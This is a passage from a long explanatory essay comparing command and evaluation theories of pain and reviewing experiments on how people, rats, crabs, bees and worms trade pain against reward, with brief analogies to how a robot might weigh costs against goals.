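Philosophers of mind disagree about pain in a way that resembles the dispute over whether an agent should treat costs as fixed limits or as amounts to weigh against its goals. Imperativists think that a pain is a command, such as an order to keep weight off a sprained ankle. Evaluativists think that an unpleasant pain is an estimate, which represents the state of the ankle as bad. The main imperativists all allow other goals to override the command, and one of them comes very close to treating pain as an amount to be weighed, so the two theories don't match the two ways of treating costs neatly.

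Both camps agree that how an experience feels depends on its content, meaning what it represents or calls for. The belief that a door is open is true or false, whereas the order "Open the door!" is something a person can carry out or fail to. The camps disagree about which kind of content makes a pain feel as it does.

### A command with a priority

Klein (2015), in *Imperativism*, gives every pain a content of the same form:

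Keep B from E (with priority P)!

B stands for a body part, E for a type of action, and P for a ranking that accounts for the pain's intensity. The content of an ache might be "Keep this ankle from bearing weight!", and that of a burn "Keep this skin from touching anything!" Klein is a pure imperativist. He thinks that a pain is only such a command, so the ache carries no direct information about what is wrong with the ankle. Hybrid imperativists think that a pain also represents damage.

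The command view models pain on hunger and thirst, each of which presses an animal to do one particular thing and stops once the animal has done it. These sensations leave room for planning. An animal that is hungrier than it is thirsty may still drink first if a lion is lying beside the berries. *Pain Experiences and Their Link to Action* (Coninx, 2020) quotes a later remark of Klein's that the pain of a broken ankle weighs against walking "quite regardless of your other goals". Other goals do not reduce this pressure, but they can outweigh it.

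*Pain signals are predominantly imperative* (Martínez and Klein, 2016) uses a signalling game to argue that pain is mostly a command rather than a report. In such a game, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal picks an act. Both do well if the act suits the state. The paper applies this model to signalling within a single body. A signal is mostly a report if one state produces it and many acts might suit that state, as when someone who sees a river may drink, fish or cross. It is mostly a command if many different states produce it and one act suits them all.

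Suppose a sprain, a hairline fracture, an overworked tendon and a joint about to twist are equally common, all produce the same ache, and all require rest. An observer who detected the ache would know for certain that rest was the right response but would have only a one-in-four chance of guessing the cause correctly.

An evaluativist can reply that the causes are all bad for the body, so they do have something in common. Carruthers (2023) argues in *On Valence* that unpleasantness reliably carries information about what is harmful to an animal, and that it guides choice and learning because it carries that information. On the leading theories of how signals get their content, that is enough for unpleasantness to represent badness. If "bad for the ankle" counts as a state, then the ache in the example picks out one state as well as one act, and the game no longer favours reading the ache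 as a command.

Coninx doubts the other half of the argument, that pains of one kind call for acts of one kind. On Klein's schema, a thigh cramp is a command to stop using the muscle. But nobody can stop using their intestines at will, and people with bowel cramps curl up, massage the belly or warm it. People with migraine lie still, while people with cluster headaches become restless. Klein can treat these pains as misfires of a system that works well elsewhere, but they are extremely common, and Klein rejects the idea that such a burdensome system would produce false alarms so often. The examples are stronger evidence against the schema than against imperativism in general, because Coninx grants that people respond in these ways without deliberating.

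Coninx also points out that someone who sees a venomous spider on their hand pulls the hand away, just as someone stung by nettles does, so a command to protect the hand cannot distinguish pain from fear. This is a serious problem if the command is meant to define pain, but it makes little difference to how pain should weigh against other ends, since fear and pain could carry the same command with the same priority.

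### How one command can be more intense than another

A pain can be mild or agonising, and it is not obvious how a command can be. As Klein and Martínez report in *Imperativism and Pain Intensity*, the philosophers Brian Cutter and Michael Tye turned this into an objection, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Some pains are more intense than others, and the difference is part of how they feel.
2. According to imperativists, how a pain feels depends only on the content of a command.
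3. "Please stop that bodily disturbance" and "Stop that bodily disturbance!!!" have the same content and differ only in urgency.
4. So imperativists cannot explain intensity.

Adam Pautz asked a related question: what in the content of two commands could make one pain twice as great as another?

Klein and Martínez reject the third premise. They accept that the two sentences have the same content, but say the sentences differ in politeness, not intensity. They argue that intensity is part of a command's content, because that content ranks possible outcomes as well as dividing them into obeyed and disobeyed. For example, "Raise money for Oxfam!" can mean that any amount will do, or that more is better. These are different commands even though they are obeyed in the same outcomes, because only the second ranks a large donation above a small one.

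That ranking covers outcomes in which other commands win. The illustration is Autovon, a Cold War telephone network for the US military, designed to work during a nuclear attack. Its keypads had an extra column of four keys with which callers set the precedence of a call, and the network could cut off a less important call to make room for a more important one. "Immediate" ranked above "routine" and below "flash". The precedence of an immediate call thus implied two preferences:

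- It is better to connect this call and drop a routine one than the reverse.
- It is better to drop this call and connect a flash one than the reverse.

An immediate call should therefore sometimes fail by its own ranking. According to Klein and Martínez, pain works the same way. A pain in the ankle is more intense than a pain in the finger if both pains' commands rank tending the ankle and neglecting the finger above the reverse.

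Two commands to do the same thing have to be compared more indirectly, by what each one outranks. Suppose a prophet and a pastor both order someone to repent, the sooner the better. The same outcomes satisfy both commands, but only the pastor would let the sinner move a car out of a fire lane first. The prophet's command is more intense because it outranks something that the pastor's does not. Two pains in the same ankle on different days can differ in intensity in the same way.

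All of these comparisons need only an ordering, not amounts. Klein and Martínez see this as an advantage because it is unclear whether pain has a true magnitude. People in laboratories readily judge one pain to be twice as strong as another, but the task assumes that they can judge ratios, and the curve fitted to their answers could fit almost any rising pattern.

They reply to Pautz that a command's ranking can be detailed enough to specify, in effect, how much would make up for each pain, and this yields ratios. If one dollar exactly makes up for one pain and two dollars for another, the second pain is twice as intense. They add that a numerical scale follows if the rankings satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which also underlie the reward hypothesis.

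But the ranking may not support ratios everywhere. Klein and Martínez describe a case in which pains can be compared with each other by ratio, and so can hungers, but a pain is only worse than a hunger, not some number of times worse. Other commands may not be comparable at all, which would violate the completeness axiom. For example, if a charity asks someone to raise money and the head of their department orders them to repaint their office, each task ranks first under its own command, and neither command is more intense.

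### Why orderings are hard to add up

Klein and Martínez give the example of a hiker whose foot pain is more intense than either their hunger or their thirst. The hiker can stop, or walk on towards food and water. If the thirst is 4 and the hunger 3, the reasons for walking add up to 7, which outweighs a pain of 5 but not a pain of 8. The order of intensity is the same in both cases, so it cannot by itself determine whether the hiker should stop.

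Martínez, in *Pain as Reasons*, offers a way to combine rankings into a plan. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of outcomes that they put in opposite orders. Each goal, desire or pain has a weight between 0 and 1, and the best plan is the ranking with the smallest total disagreement:

total disagreement = sum of (weight × distance between the plan and that ranking)

Suppose the hiker can rest, walk slowly or walk fast. Ranked by pain, the options go from best to worst in that order. Ranked by hunger or by thirst, they go in reverse. Pain has a weight of 0.5, and hunger and thirst have weights of 0.3 each. The pain order differs from the other two rankings on all three pairs of options, for a total of 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.8. The reverse order differs only from the pain ranking, for a total of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Every other order has a total between these, so the reverse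 order has the lowest total and the hiker walks fast. If the weight of pain rises to 0.7, the reverse order's total rises to 2.1 and the hiker rests.

The method works only because it reintroduces numbers as weights. It also counts disagreements without measuring how much is at stake in each. The three outcomes have the same order in the thirst ranking whether the hiker is slightly thirsty or close to collapse, so the plan changes only if the weight on thirst changes.

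Martínez suggests that people have a good deal of control over how much weight they give an intention, such as a plan to study all night, but very little over the weight they give a toothache. For instance, a person might be able to set a pain's weight only between 0.25 and 0.27. This resembles LeCun's proposal to make an agent's intrinsic costs immutable, except that here the weight is nearly fixed. This limited control also explains how a pain can be hard to disregard but still possible to outweigh.

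### Intensity as the sacrifice a command calls for

Kauppinen (2020), in *Relational Imperativism About Affective Valence*, objects that the telephone network is too special a case because its calls carry codes that refer to one another. Very simple creatures can feel pain, and Kauppinen finds it implausible that their pains contain rankings of other commands. On Kauppinen's simpler account, a command is more forceful if it calls for a greater opportunity cost, which is the value of what one gives up by obeying.

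An officer might order soldiers to hold the line at any cost, or to hold it at the cost of some but not nearly all of their lives. Kauppinen compares how the two orders rank three outcomes:

| Outcome | Loss | Rank under "at any cost" | Rank under the qualified order |
|---|---|---|---|
| They hold the line with some casualties | up to 5 | 1 | 1 |
| They hold the line and all die | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| They abandon the line and all escape | 0 | 3 | 2 |

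The orders differ only in whether holding the line is worth every soldier's life. One command is more forceful than another if it calls for obedience even at a greater loss, and a more intense pain is a more forceful command. If the pain in the hiker's feet calls for stopping at a loss of up to 5, the hiker should stop when stopping means a loss of 4 and walk on when it means a loss of 6.

That makes the intensity of a pain the most that a person should give up to obey it, so in effect it sets how much the pain weighs against other goods. This maximum differs from a pain limit, which caps how much pain an agent may accept, however much it would gain, because Kauppinen's figure caps how much the agent should lose to protect itself. Only a command to be obeyed "at any cost" gives a strict priority, and Kauppinen thinks that even this command has unspoken exceptions, such as the destruction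 of humanity.

This simplicity has a drawback, because losses of 5 and 10 can be compared only if there is already a scale for everything a person might give up. Klein and Martínez were trying to do without such a scale. Kauppinen denies that feelings provide it. People also base decisions on what they believe is right and on their existing plans and commitments, and "utility" is just a name for the resulting ranking.

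### Felt badness as the scale of choice

Evaluativists think that feelings do provide the scale, at least for intuitive choices. In the version that Bain defends, a person in unpleasant pain has an experience that represents a disturbance in the body and also represents the disturbance as bad for them. Cutter and Tye hold a similar view. Intensity is then no mystery, because some things are worse than others. Kauppinen, who rejects the theory, reconstructs the best argument for it:

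1. The way an experience feels matches its content.
2. The content of a pain in the ankle makes it reasonable to keep weight off the ankle, and to judge that the damage is bad.
3. It can do this only if it represents the damage as bad.
4. So an unpleasant pain represents something as bad.

The matching argument for imperativism starts from the same first premise but appeals to motivation instead of reasons. An unpleasant feeling can by itself move a person to act, whereas a description can do so only with some further desire. So the feeling must contain a command.

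Carruthers replies that unpleasantness need not move a person directly, because it can influence a decision that does. When an animal flinches from a threat, the same appraisal produces both the urge to withdraw and a feeling of badness, and the feeling does not cause the urge. An evaluativist can therefore accept that pain involves commands but deny that the commands make it unpleasant. Robots with a withdrawal reflex and a learned estimate of future pain have the same division between command and evaluation.

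Carruthers holds that pleasantness and unpleasantness, which psychologists call valence, represent value roughly, much as a person can see which of two flocks of birds is larger without counting. On this account, a person choosing between options imagines each one, feels good or bad about it to some degree, and usually picks the one that feels best overall, unless it conflicts with an existing goal. The comparison also includes the likelihood of success and the effort required. Carruthers prefers to call valence a common scale rather than a common currency, because largely separate brain networks handle positive and negative valence. The theory requires pain, pleasure and effort to be comparable in amount, though whether experiments support a single scale is a separate question.

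Carruthers also cites evidence from the brain against the view that unpleasantness is a command. If it were, we would expect to find it in areas that prepare movements or track current goals. Studies instead associate it with networks that link the amygdala, the anterior insula and parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes. This is evidence against a command to perform a particular movement, but weaker evidence against a command as unspecific as "do something about this", which the brain might not represent in movement areas at all.

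Bain's main objection to imperativism is that pain can still give a person a reason to act after its command has lost any authority it had. *The Imperative View of Pain* (Bain, 2011) describes a person who feels agony when the back of their hand is lightly caressed. The person knows that the caress is harmless and that their pain system is malfunctioning, but they still have an excellent reason to pull the hand away. The example is persuasive, but it is awkward for evaluativists too, because the person also knows that the estimate of badness is false.

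According to Kauppinen, the command gets its authority from something the person already cares about, such as staying uninjured. This explains why a pain has more influence than a stranger's order. It does not obviously explain the caress, so Kauppinen adds a separate concern to avoid unpleasant experiences.

### "Less of me"

Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward make that concern part of the pain itself. According to their theory, reflexive imperativism, an unpleasant experience is a command to have less of that very type of experience. Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, writes its content as "Get less of me!" and uses four cases to argue that the badness of things and the unpleasantness of experiences can come apart:

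- A hungry woman outside a cake shop has no money. The cake looks good to her, but her desire for it feels unpleasant.
- A general and a saint are both proud of saving a village. The general enjoys the pride, and the saint, who values humility, does not.
- A man full of anaesthetic looks at the damage his dentist has done. His mouth looks terrible to him, but the sight is not unpleasant.
- A man wakes up miserable about nothing in particular.

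Carruthers answers that these cases usually involve more than one appraisal. The cake seems good while the frustration seems bad, and the saint's pride seems shameful to the saint. The dentist's patient recognises the damage without feeling it as bad. To a depressed person, nothing seems good, and that itself seems bad. Each answer is plausible, but Barlassina complains that evaluativists need a different one for each case. The saint is the hardest case, because if the pride represents the saint's deeds as good, it ought to be partly pleasant, and by stipulation it isn't.

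The command and estimate theories give similar accounts of choice. Barlassina and Carruthers both think that people choose by imagining their options and comparing the feelings that result. In Barlassina's account, someone deciding between pizza and pasta imagines tasting each, and the mind compares the strengths of two commands to have more of the experience. Carruthers thinks the person imagines the foods themselves and compares estimates of their value. In both accounts, the person chooses the option that produces the stronger feeling, and Carruthers concedes that neither theory gains a strong advantage from how it describes the comparison.

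The two views differ on what the agent is trying to reduce. If pain represents damage as bad, the remedy is to deal with the damage, but if pain is a command to have less pain, anything that ends the pain will satisfy it, including a painkiller. Barlassina argues that people still tend to deal with the cause because most unpleasant states contain two commands. An unpleasant thirst is a command to drink and also a command to get rid of the thirst. Drinking satisfies both, so a mind that tries to satisfy as many commands as possible will choose it. Unpleasantness also strengthens motivation, so someone enjoying a film may ignore a neutral desire for water but get up for an unpleasant one.

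That answer works only if the act that would fix the problem is available. It also does not address Carruthers's observation that people stare at gruesome accidents. A command to have less of the experience should make them look away, whereas it makes sense to pay attention to something bad.

### Pain that does not move people

The hardest cases for any theory are those in which pain and its effects separate. People whom a stroke has left with pain asymbolia, for example, say that their pain is not unpleasant. When burnt or pricked with a pin, they do not pull away or wince, and often they smile or laugh. Bain uses the condition against the pure imperativism that Klein defended at the time:

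1. If a pain is nothing but a command that gives a person an urge to act, nobody can feel pain without such an urge.
2. People with asymbolia say that they feel pain, and they had ordinary pains before their strokes, so they know what they are talking about.
3. They show no sign of an urge to protect themselves, not even a suppressed one.
4. So there is more to pain than a command.

Other supposed examples are less convincing. Patients on morphine sometimes say that they still feel pain but it no longer bothers them. They still flinch at a pinprick, however, so Bain thinks the drug may have removed only their anxiety about the pain. With asymbolia, a pure imperativist could reject the second premise and say that these patients feel a neutral sensation that used to accompany their pains and mistake it for pain itself. One of them did say, "It hurts indeed, but I don't really know what that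 is." Bain accepts that this is possible, but asks why such a sensation, if it exists, should not count as part of pain.

Unpleasantness also seems to occur without pain. After a stroke, one man described a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder when researchers applied a stimulus that would normally hurt. He wanted to avoid it but refused to call it even a slight pain. Together, the cases suggest that detecting damage and minding it are separate, which fits evaluativism and hybrid imperativism better than pure imperativism.

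Klein's explanation is that people with asymbolia have stopped caring about their bodies. Martínez (2023), in *Grahek-Style Imperativism*, compares this to getting a text message about the theft of a stranger's bicycle. The recipient understands the message and has no reason to act on it. But a constant stream of such messages would distract even someone who did not care about the bicycle, whereas people with asymbolia ignore their pain without effort. Indifference therefore cannot fully explain the condition. Martínez prefers the view that the brain works gradually from how things are towards what to do next, and that pain changes from a report into a command along the way. On this view, some of the information is lost in asymbolia before the process is complete.

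Kauppinen agrees with Klein about the missing concern for the body and uses it against evaluativists. Kauppinen argues that if pain simply represents damage as bad, indifference shouldn't make it less unpleasant, since a person could think something is bad for them and not care. Evaluativists such as Bain say that damage no longer seems bad to someone who has stopped caring about their body, but this makes the estimate depend on the person's concerns as well as the state of the body.

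The bicycle messages also show why a robot that gave pain zero weight in its choices would not quite reproduce asymbolia. The alarm could still interrupt the robot's task every few seconds. To behave like a person with asymbolia, the robot would also have to stop these interruptions.

### Which theories fit a price, a rank or a limit

These philosophers are explaining pain, not designing machines, so the last column of the table is an inference from their theories.

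| Theory | What makes one pain worse than another | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|
| Klein and Martínez | Its command outranks more alternatives | A rank, or a price if the ranking is detailed enough |
| Kauppinen | Its command calls for a greater sacrifice | A price |
| Carruthers | It represents something as worse | A price on estimated harm |
| Barlassina | Its command to reduce the experience is stronger | A price on the signal itself |

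Ranking pain differs most clearly from giving it a numerical badness when many small goals can be met at once. Suppose a robot ranks avoiding the hot corridor above delivering a routine parcel and below delivering an urgent one. If it treats its ranking as Autovon treated calls, it will refuse to enter the heat for one routine parcel, and also for fifty. If it instead gave the trip a badness of 6 and each routine parcel a value of 3, it would go for three. The ranking is a strict priority, but pain sits in the middle of it, at a level that depends on the pain's intensity.

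None of the four theories supports a hard limit on pain. Kauppinen's "at any cost" comes closest, but it describes an extreme case, not ordinary pain. A designer who wants a hard limit has to argue for it on other grounds.

The theories also support a changing weight less than they may seem to. Carruthers notes that the more pain people expect from a stimulus, the more they feel. An evaluativist can say that people's estimate of the harm has changed but the weight on that estimate has not. Martínez's narrow range of weights leaves a little more room for adjustment, but not enough for a weight like the one in Mahajan and colleagues' simulations, which rises and falls with surprise.

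## How people and animals trade pain against reward

Researchers measure how much pain a person or animal will accept for a given reward by giving people, rats, crabs and bees choices that involve both, since a theory of what pain is can't predict the answer. Some people think pain has a single weight relative to reward, and others think the weight changes. Both sides cite these choices as evidence, but many of the best-known experiments fit either view.

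### Adding up discomfort

The physiologist Cabanac (1991) argued that people and animals settle conflicts between their needs by maximising the sum of pleasure and displeasure. On this view, someone will do something unpleasant if it comes with enough pleasure to make up for it.

In one test, volunteers in swimsuits and tennis shoes walked on a treadmill in a climate-controlled chamber at 3 kilometres an hour. They rated the temperature and the exercise separately at every combination of five slopes, from level to 24 per cent, and five temperatures, from 5 to 25 degrees. In later sessions the experimenters fixed either the slope or the temperature and let the volunteers adjust the other. The volunteers chose a cold room when the slope was steep and a lukewarm one when the treadmill was level. They chose the combinations whose two earlier ratings had the best total. The same method predicted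 how people would mix sweet and sour drinks, and how they would balance chest discomfort against leg discomfort while climbing 300 metres.

These results look like a sum of feelings with constant weights, but how much each degree matters to a person can still change all the time. The volunteers rated each temperature while walking on a particular slope, so their ratings already included any effect of the exercise on how the cold felt. Cabanac also stressed that the pleasantness of a stimulus such as heat depends on the state of the body, as in Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward.

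Pain and money are harder to add up, because no regulated quantity in the body links them. In *Money versus pain*, Cabanac (1986) paid ten men to sit against a wall without a seat, which soon makes the thighs hurt. Across sessions, he paid them at five different rates, from 0.2 to about 7.8 French francs per 20 seconds, each 2.5 times the one before. In one other session, he paid a lump sum. The men first reported pain after about 15 seconds, and their ratings then rose linearly with time. The time they held out rose with the logarithm of the pay, so each 2.5-fold increase added roughly the same number of seconds.

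If a franc is always worth the same and each unit of reported pain is always equally bad, a man should stop when the pain of another second outweighs the pay for it. Since pain rose in a straight line, raising the pay 39-fold should have made him last 39 times as long after the pain began. Cabanac concluded that money loses utility when people weigh it against pain. However, extra francs may be worth less to people whether or not pain is involved, and tired thighs eventually give way at any rate of pay. Either would flatten the curve of endurance against pay, even if each unit of pain were always equally bad.

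### Shells, sugar and heat

Cabanac also studied rats. In an experiment that Brown and Birch (2025) describe in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, thirsty rats had to cross a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink, and the experimenters varied the temperature of the tunnel and the sweetness of the drink. The rats drank a little more each time the tunnel was warmer or the drink was sweeter. The experimenters could use the results to predict how much a rat would drink at a combination of temperature and sweetness it had not experienced.

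If the rats had ranked warmth strictly above sweetness, sweetness would have made no difference once the tunnel was cold enough. Brown and Birch mention that much earlier studies of electric shocks and eating did find such a cut-off. Animals may therefore weigh mild discomfort gradually against reward and treat severe pain more like a limit, though comparing such different studies cannot establish that.

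The best-known experiments on invertebrates use hermit crabs, which live in the empty shells of sea snails. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes two that Elwood and Appel reported in 2009. They induced crabs to move into shells adapted to shock the abdomen, some from a species that hermit crabs prefer and others from a species they like much less. In one experiment, the voltage started low and slowly rose. The type of shell didn't affect the voltage at which the crabs first flinched, but crabs in the less preferred shells got out at a lower voltage. In the other experiment, the crabs received ten shocks of constant voltage, 20 seconds apart, and more of them left the less preferred shells than the preferred ones.

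The flinch resembles the robot reflexes described earlier, which don't depend on the value of the task, but the decision to leave depends on what the crab would give up. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* adds that crabs are less likely to leave when the water smells of a predator, and that fish weigh avoiding shocks against food or the company of another fish.

All of this can be explained if the crab gives each volt of shock a fixed weight. Suppose a good shell is worth 10 to a crab, a poor one is worth 5, and each volt subtracts 1. The crab then leaves the good shell above 10 volts and the poor one above 5. The smell of a predator makes any shell more valuable, so it raises both thresholds. Brown and Birch also report that for 24 hours after a shock, crabs are more willing to investigate other shells and move into them. The crabs could have learned to value their own shell less, or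 they could have become more averse to shocks in general. Distinguishing these explanations would require offering the crab a choice that doesn't involve the shell.

Bumblebees make a similar trade. Gibbons and colleagues, whose work Brown and Birch review, let bees choose between a feeder at room temperature and an unpleasantly hot one. When both held equally sweet sugar water, the bees overwhelmingly chose the cooler feeder. When the hot feeder's sugar water was moderately sweeter, they divided between the two, and when it was much sweeter, most chose the hot one. In a follow-up with only 10 bees, the feeders were empty, so the bees were choosing from memory, and they still landed in the same pattern.

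The mixed choices in the middle could come from bees that were each nearly indifferent, or from bees that each had a sharp cut-off at a different level of sweetness. The rats provide better evidence of a gradual trade, because the amount a single rat drinks can vary by degrees.

### A trade-off in three neurons

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, also makes such trades. Experimenters put a harmful barrier of copper or concentrated fructose between the worm and a source of diacetyl, an odour that usually means food. The worm is more likely to cross when the odour is stronger, when the barrier is weaker, or when it has not eaten for a few hours.

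Biologists have mapped every neuron in the worm, so they can trace how it makes this trade-off. One pair of neurons detects diacetyl and makes the worm more likely to move forward, while another pair detects fructose and makes it more likely to reverse. The signals converge on one or more neurons further along, which in effect compute a weighted sum. In some cases three neurons are enough to make the trade-off. Brown and Birch find no sign that the worm represents the food, the barrier or itself.

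Hunger changes the worm's sensory signals. In a well-fed worm, a feedback loop uses tyramine, a slow chemical messenger, to strengthen the aversive signal from the fructose detector. Food deprivation suppresses this loop, so the same fructose produces a weaker signal. Hunger also makes the food-odour detectors more sensitive through other signals. In the terms used for robots, hunger weakens the aversive signal and strengthens the goal. An observer could not tell how much each change contributes from crossing rates alone.

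Scientists generally count motivational trade-offs as evidence of sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, as Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023) point out in *What if worms were sentient?*. The worm is a problem for this view because it makes such trade-offs too. Brown and Birch refuse to drop the test merely because a worm passes it, since nobody can rule out that the worm is sentient. They argue that the evidence depends on the mechanism behind the trade-off, which might be conscious deliberation, competition between several felt states, habits trained by an unconscious reward signal, or a fixed rule. Some parasitoid wasps, for example, leave a patch of hosts with a probability that depends on how many hosts they have met there. Natural selection produced this rule, so the wasp can balance laying eggs now against finding better patches elsewhere without weighing the two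 itself.

Brown and Birch also consider the objection that pain often makes choosing harder. It distracts from other tasks, and people in pain give too much weight to stopping the current pain, even compared with future pain. They reply that pain might hinder careful reasoning and still drive an older, faster kind of choice. They consider a trade-off better evidence of sentience when the animal draws on memory, combines several senses and represents its surroundings. The trade-offs in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features, while those in nematodes have none. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* similarly argues that Cabanac's theory can explain choices based on value without showing that every such choice involves conscious pleasure.

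### Subtraction or changed sensitivity

All these animals accept more harm for a better reward, but they would do so under almost any rule that weighs the two. A more informative test is to measure how pain changes the value of the reward. Pain might only subtract a constant amount from that value, or it might also reduce sensitivity to reward, so that each extra unit of money or food counts for less.

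Suppose a shock either subtracts 6 points, or subtracts 3 points and cuts the value of any reward that comes with it by a quarter.

| Reward | Value if pain subtracts 6 | Value if pain also dulls the reward | Cost of the shock in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 40 | 34 | 27 | 13 |

When pain dulls sensitivity to reward, the same shock takes away more value as the reward grows. This contradicts the common intuition that pain should matter less when the goal is important.

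The two rules also differ when pain is unavoidable. Suppose two jobs both involve the shock. One pays 40 and the other pays 20, but the better-paid job takes 16 more points of effort. If the shock only subtracts a constant, it lowers the value of both jobs equally, and the agent takes the better-paid job because the extra pay of 20 exceeds the extra effort. If the shock also removes a quarter of the pay's value, the extra pay is worth only 15, so the agent takes the easier job.

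Talmi, Dayan and colleagues (2009), in *How Humans Integrate the Prospects of Pain and Reward during Choice*, tested the two hypotheses on people. On each trial, participants saw two faces and an amount of money. Choosing one face led to an outcome 75 per cent of the time, and choosing the other led to one 25 per cent of the time. The outcome combined the money, which could be a gain or a loss of up to 57 pence, with either a painful shock or a light touch. If m is the money and c is the cost of the shock in pence, the advantage of the likelier face on a pain trial is

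0.75 × (m − c) − 0.25 × (m − c) = 0.5 × (m − c)

A participant who simply subtracts the pain should therefore pick the likelier face whenever the money is worth more than the shock.

People do not always choose consistently, so the researchers looked at how the chance of picking the likelier face rose with the money on offer. Subtraction shifts that curve to the right, because more money is needed for the same chance. Reduced sensitivity makes the curve less steep. The researchers fitted several models to the choices of 18 people, each of whom completed 192 pain trials and 192 touch trials. They scored each model on its fit, with a penalty for complexity, and a lower score is better.

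| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Only money counts | 4128 |
| Pain subtracts an amount that varies at random between trials | 3878 |
| Pain subtracts a constant | 3851 |
| Pain subtracts a constant and changes sensitivity to money | 3841 |

Talmi and colleagues conclude that pain reduces sensitivity to reward, but most of the improvement in their model's score came from adding the constant. The constant lowered the score by 277, and adding the change in sensitivity lowered it by another 10. The change in sensitivity improved the raw fit by 118, but it required an extra parameter for each participant, and the penalty for those parameters offset most of that gain. Eleven people had less steep curves on pain trials. For the other seven, pain only shifted the curve, as subtraction predicts.

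A flatter curve can also mean that people made more mistakes. Brown and Birch cite experiments in which pain disrupted simple tasks, such as telling high tones from low ones, and the threat of worse pain increased some of these effects. Someone distracted by the prospect of a shock would choose more erratically even if they valued money just as much. Brain scans gave the sensitivity hypothesis some independent support, since the response to expected money in the ventral striatum and part of the anterior cingulate cortex was weaker on pain trials. But the researchers couldn't look for a matching subtraction in the brain because of how the scanning analysis was designed.

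The experiment used one strength of shock for each person, so it cannot show whether people weigh twice the pain twice as heavily. The money was also large relative to the pain. At the higher offers, participants picked the likelier face about as often with shocks as with touches, so only the smaller offers could distinguish the models.

### Painful pineapples

In *Phasic and tonic pain serve distinct functions during adaptive behaviour*, Tong, Denison and colleagues (2025) had 25 volunteers in virtual-reality headsets walk around a 4-metre-square patch of forest, picking pineapples and dropping them into baskets for points worth up to £10. Yellow pineapples were harmless, but green ones gave a shock to the middle finger of the hand that grasped them. The shock had one of five strengths, which stayed the same throughout each one-minute round.

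The share of green pineapples that people picked fell in a roughly straight line as the pain rating rose, and people went further to reach a yellow one. To put a number on the trade, the researchers fitted a model to each person's choices:

value of a fruit = reward − cost of the shock − cost of the movement

Moving the hand up or down cost about three times as much as moving it the same distance sideways. The equation, which is the fixed-price formula with pain and effort as separate costs, captured the aversion to both. But the researchers assumed that the terms add up and did not compare this model with one in which pain changes the value of the points, so their result does not contradict Talmi and colleagues.

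In a second experiment, an inflated cuff squeezed the volunteers' unused arm on half the rounds, causing a lasting pain meant to imitate a mild injury. The cuff changed neither the ratings of the shocks nor the share of green pineapples. For each extra point of rated pain, that share fell by 2.9 percentage points without the cuff and by 2.8 with it. The margin of error on each figure was roughly a quarter to a third, so the study could have missed a modest change.

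The cuff did slow people down. They moved less quickly and collected less fruit. Tong and colleagues explain this with a model in which hurrying costs effort and dawdling costs the reward that one could be earning. In its simplest form, an action that takes time t costs

C ÷ t + R × t

where C is the cost of vigour and R is the average reward per second. The total is lowest when t is the square root of C ÷ R. If R is 1, raising C from 4 to 9 lengthens the best time from 2 seconds to 3. Tong and colleagues found a higher C when the cuff was on.

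The result suggests that a damaged robot could protect itself without changing how heavily it weighs pain. A robot with a worn joint could increase its penalty for moving fast and keep the same rule for choosing between corridors. It would then do less work per hour but accept the same risks for the same parcels.

### When the goal turns the pain down

In all these models, the animal or person feels the full pain and then decides whether the reward is worth it. The neuroscientist Howard Fields proposed in 2006 that the brain can also suppress pain when a goal matters more. According to his motivation-decision model, the brain continually decides whether to respond to signals of damage or to something else. If something else matters more, such as escaping a predator or eating when starved, pathways from the brain to the spinal cord weaken the signals before they produce the usual pain and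 withdrawal. If the injury matters most, the same pathways can strengthen the signals.

In a robot, a goal that weakened the heat signal would affect choices in the same way as the faulty heat sensor in the two-corridor example. The robot would act as if pain mattered less, and it could enter corridors that its pain limit should rule out. If it learned from the weakened signal, it would remember the hot corridor as cooler than it is, and it might go through again carrying a parcel that is not worth the damage.

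The worm's suppressed feedback loop is the clearest case here of a need weakening a warning signal. Brown and Birch also mention evidence that positive states in insects can reduce nociception through more elaborate central circuits. The crab results point the other way. If a good shell weakened the shock signal early on, crabs in good shells should have needed a higher voltage to flinch, and they did not. In the experiment by Talmi and colleagues, the skin's response to a shock was stronger when the shock came with a gain than with a loss or no money.

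Neither result refutes Fields. Skin responses measure general arousal, which money and a shock together could increase, and a few pence matters far less than escaping a predator. A good test would use a goal that clearly matters more than avoiding the pain, and measure both the signal and the choice.

### Does the brain have a common currency?

Giving pain a fixed weight requires a scale on which to compare it with everything else. Researchers dispute whether brains have one. *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* (Spurrett, 2014) distinguishes two ideas that are easily confused. An ultimate currency is a quantity that an observer can use to describe an agent's choices, such as how much each choice contributes to the number of surviving offspring. A proximal currency is a set of states inside the agent that represent value and that the agent uses to choose. A chess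 program that scores each position has a proximal currency. The giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* avoids eating its own eggs without using one. It eats almost any animal matter it meets, but while laying eggs it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving.

Neuroeconomists, who study the brain mechanisms of choice, often argue that the brain compares options on a common scale, called a proximal currency. One argument is that an animal has only one body, so it must weigh competing needs against each other before it moves. Another is that animals' choices are orderly. Shizgal and Conover gave rats a choice between pleasant tastes and electrical stimulation of the brain, and the rats valued a combination of the two at about the sum of their separate values. Many studies have also found neurons whose activity rises and falls with the value of an option, especially in the orbitofrontal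 cortex. Carruthers reaches a related view from the philosophy of pain, that felt goodness and badness are the scale for intuitive choices.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that neurons thought to encode value could instead be tracking attention, vigour or the planned action, which tend to change along with value. People can also choose without putting a value on anything. A person using the "priority heuristic" compares the options on one feature and moves on to the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice. Such rules can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no consistent scale of value allows. Hayden and Niv suggest that animals may often learn directly which action to take, without storing what each outcome is worth. They also warn that if value can shift with every recent event, it can be made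 to fit any choice and so doesn't explain why one was made. The claim that a reward function is fixed has the same problem when the designer can put anything into the state.

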